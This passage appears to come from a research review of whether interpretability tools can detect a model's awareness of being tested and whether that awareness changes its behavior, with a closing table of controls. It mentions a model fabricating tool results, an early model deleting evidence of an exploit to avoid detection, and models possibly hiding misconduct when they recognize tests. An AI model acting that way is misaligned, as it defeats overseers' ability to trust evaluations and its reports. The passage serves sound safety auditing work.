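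|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian Lens score | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best activation oracle score | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of the tools worked reliably across the four datasets, and all performed close to chance on Triggers. Even these results overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers chose the best version of each tool by its results on the same datasets, and the BBH scores partly reflect how the prompts are worded. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

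A single good result can be misleading. One of the probes, fitted to prompts that explicitly describe an evaluation or real use, scored 0.931 on BBH but 0.477 on user conversations, and its BBH score fell to 0.427 when the researchers read the activation at the start of the reasoning. Much of the apparent benefit of training the oracle comes from the choice of question and layer. The untrained model scored 0.362 with the trained oracle's best question and layer, but 0.580 with its own best combination, not far below the trained oracle's 0.632.

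Simple tools were therefore no safer in this study. The Jacobian Lens did somewhat better than the oracle, but the probes gave unreliable scores even though they cannot invent sentences. The study did not include NLAs, so it doesn't test Anthropic's measurement directly.

The symbol is also an imperfect label for awareness. It appears mostly where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). Its correlation with remarks about a requester's hidden intent to test the model is slightly negative (−0.09), so a tool could lose points for correctly detecting suspicion about intent. The symbol almost never appears in scenarios where the model acts as an agent, including the kind used to test for blackmail, even after the system prompt has announced an evaluation. This makes the label least useful in the cases that most worry safety testers. Some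 of the low scores may therefore reflect faults in the label.

### Errors in grading explanations

When there are thousands of explanations, another language model usually decides whether each one mentions a test. Two researchers on Anthropic's study graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with this grader on 97%. That is high agreement for most purposes, but the rule that flags a transcript when at least one of its 50 explanations mentions a test needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. Even if a check of 186 explanations found no false alarms, the true rate could still be 1.6%, which would be enough to flag 55% of transcripts. The coding conversations show that the rate is much lower for ordinary text. It could be higher for benchmark questions because, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the grader's main difficulty was telling references to a test apart from descriptions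 of a task's format.

Graders can also miss consistent differences between explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood showed a language model 40 pairs of NLA explanations and asked it to pick the one in each pair that came from a run in which outside pressure had changed the target model's answer. To test this grader, Sood inserted the same unusual word into every explanation from the changed runs and none of the others, so a grader that noticed the word could have been right every time. It was right 43.0% of the time with explanations from one NLA and 70.5% of the time with those from another, where guessing would give 50%.

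The judge did well when a sentence in the explanation named the influence outright. Anthropic's grader has a task more like this one because it looks specifically for tests. The planted word case is more worrying for open-ended investigations, in which a model reads many explanations and reports whatever seems important. If that model finds nothing, the explanations may be uninformative or the model may have missed something.

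Bazzani and Mossing measured false alarms on a related task. They gave Qwen3 8B clerical jobs that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without saying so. A judge then looked for signs in the NLA's explanations that the model knew the result was false. On honest transcripts, the false-positive rate was about 1%. That is low for a single explanation, but suppose a transcript is flagged when the judge finds such signs in at least one of 50 explanations. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, this rule would wrongly flag 39% of honest transcripts.

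### Whether awareness changed what the model did

An auditor may have good evidence that a model recognized a test but still not know whether recognizing it made the model behave well. The same problem arises in experiments with hints, where researchers can check what caused the behavior.

Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had influenced it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, the square had not. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge then used the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square to try to tell the two kinds apart.

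Fraser-Taliente and colleagues earlier used similar questions to test whether explanations revealed if the squares marked correct answers. A verbalizer can report this by recovering the text, because it is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked about the model's behavior under a different prompt. Their improved NLA, which reads many layers and earlier positions, did no better on these questions than the standard one.

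Sood found the same gap between reporting an influence and reporting its effect. The experiments put pressure on the model through cues such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people had chosen a certain option. A simple classifier that counted words in the explanations predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814 and the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.992. Its AUROC for predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer was only 0.601, slightly below the 0.616 obtained from the answer alone.

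A linear probe on the same activations did better, most clearly for the claim about what most people chose (0.859, against 0.577 for the explanations). Sood takes this as evidence that the activations contained the information and the NLA left it out. But a changed answer always agrees with the suggested option, so the probe could have detected that agreement, which is visible in the transcript. A stricter test would use only cases in which the answer agrees with the suggestion, and compare how well the probe and the explanations identify the answers the model would have given anyway.

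The broadest test comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) and uses behavior from realistic conversations. An AI agent searched thousands of prompts for odd behavior, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers turned such results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by 15 or less.

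Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and estimated the probability that such a claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The tools did not improve its estimates over reading the transcript alone. This result held for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but the result did not change. The tools did affect individual predictions, but they made them worse about as often as they made them better.

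The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected the two. NLA explanations explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with audits of models trained to keep a secret. In those audits, the secret often shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can notice it without establishing causation.

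Evaluation awareness seems to partly resemble both cases. The prompt may not mention a test, so a mention of one in a tool's explanation stands out. But the clues that gave the model the idea, and the idea's effect on the answer, are as hard to identify as any other cause. This suggests that the tools are better suited to detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested than to showing that the suspicion changed its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that future tools might do better, and their test covers only behavior with a cause that a prompt edit can isolate. They consider its negative result a bad sign for harder questions, including whether unverbalized awareness drove a behavior.

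Auditors often use NLA explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means. Even for this purpose, comparing the explanations with the transcript is worthwhile. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone in the four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, including the one on unexpected replies in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

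Šekrst and Geld raise a further problem with treating explanations as hypotheses. This works well for ordinary behavior, where an independent check exists. But auditors most want the tool for cases of evaluation awareness and strategic deception, where a hypothesis may never be checked independently.

### How system cards report these readings

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results. In October 2025, it withheld full results from the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 for three groups of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often remarked that they were tests. In the same passage, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote, "we expect that the model maintained high unverbalized awareness across the board". Anthropic inferred this from the model's remarks and the similarity of the scenarios.

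Later audits relied more on activations, at first for individual cases. Bazzani and Mossing describe two such cases. In one, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA explanations suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview deleted the evidence of an exploit it had devised, and the explanations described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most such examples in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

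In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic makes two broader statements: the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and awareness of being evaluated has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". The first could be true just because evaluations and real usage differ in format. The second is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the test results, but it needs evidence from behavior.

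By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting how often the output of interpretability tools connected a model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with the tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output makes this connection. Mythos 5.2 reached this score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

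The definition of that score includes a causal claim. NLA explanations almost never stated such claims in Karvonen and colleagues' test, and Sood could not recover them from the explanations. The investigator may have had better tools or better evidence from the transcripts. But a judge that sees signs of awareness in one place and a cautious choice in another could easily infer a connection that the activations don't establish. Running the same investigator without its interpretability tools would show how much of the 43% depends on them.

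Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing evaluations or conditions, which an auditor can do with one target model and one NLA. If the auditor instead compares models using a decoder trained separately for each, a rise from 36% to 43% could come from the decoders rather than the models.

cheema makes a different criticism, that the card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction or size. This seems the most important gap. A model that recognizes 43% of its tests and behaves the same in all of them is less of a problem than one that recognizes 5% and hides its misconduct in those. Developers could estimate the effect by repeating the tests with and without a statement about testing, as peralice did, or by steering against awareness and counting how often misconduct rises. Both methods measure behavior, so neither depends on an explanation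 being right.

### What each result can support

Auditors also need to interpret the absence of an incriminating explanation, which Šekrst and Geld worry a regulator might treat as exoneration. Suppose a method flags 20% of the transcripts in which a model recognizes a test and 4% of the others, and an auditor initially puts the probability of recognition at 50%. A flag raises that probability to 83%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 45%. The absence of a flag could be stronger evidence if the method detected most cases of recognition, but no one knows its detection rate, and the blackmail results suggest that it can be low. An oracle may also fail to detect the specific concept an auditor is looking for, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found for secret words.

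Each control below addresses one source outside the model's activations that could produce a result. The last column gives the strongest claim an auditor could make if the result holds up under that control.

| Result | Outside source that could produce it | Control that excludes it | Strongest claim then allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe gives tests a high score | Formatting or wording that accompanied tests in its training texts | Vary format and context separately, and choose the layer on other data | The activations distinguish tests from other use by more than the cues that the control varied |
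| An oracle answers "evaluation" | The question, or a bias towards one answer | Ask the same question about every text, with the options in both orders | The answer depends on the activation |
| An NLA explanation mentions a test | The verbalizer's own inference from recovered text | Compare it with descriptions by an equally capable model that reads only the text | The activation adds something that this reader could not get from the text |
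| One of 50 explanations mentions a test | Rare errors by the verbalizer or grader | Measure the rate on real conversations that look like tests, and report the number of mentions | Mentions are more common in tests than in similar real conversations |
| Mentions fall when prompts look more realistic | The change of format | Keep the format and change only the evidence that this is a test | The state responds to evidence of testing |
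| Steering against awareness changes behavior | Disturbance from the added vector, or other content in it | Use random and unrelated vectors, and remove only what the activation contains | The removed content influenced this behavior |
| An investigator reports that awareness caused a choice | The investigator's inference from the transcript | Compare predictions with and without the tool, then change the evidence of testing and run the model again | The tool helps to predict how awareness affects behavior |
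| No explanation mentions a test | Unread tokens or layers, a blind spot, or a grader's oversight | Create known cases of similar strength and measure how many the whole method detects | Awareness of that kind is less likely, by an amount that depends on the detection rate |
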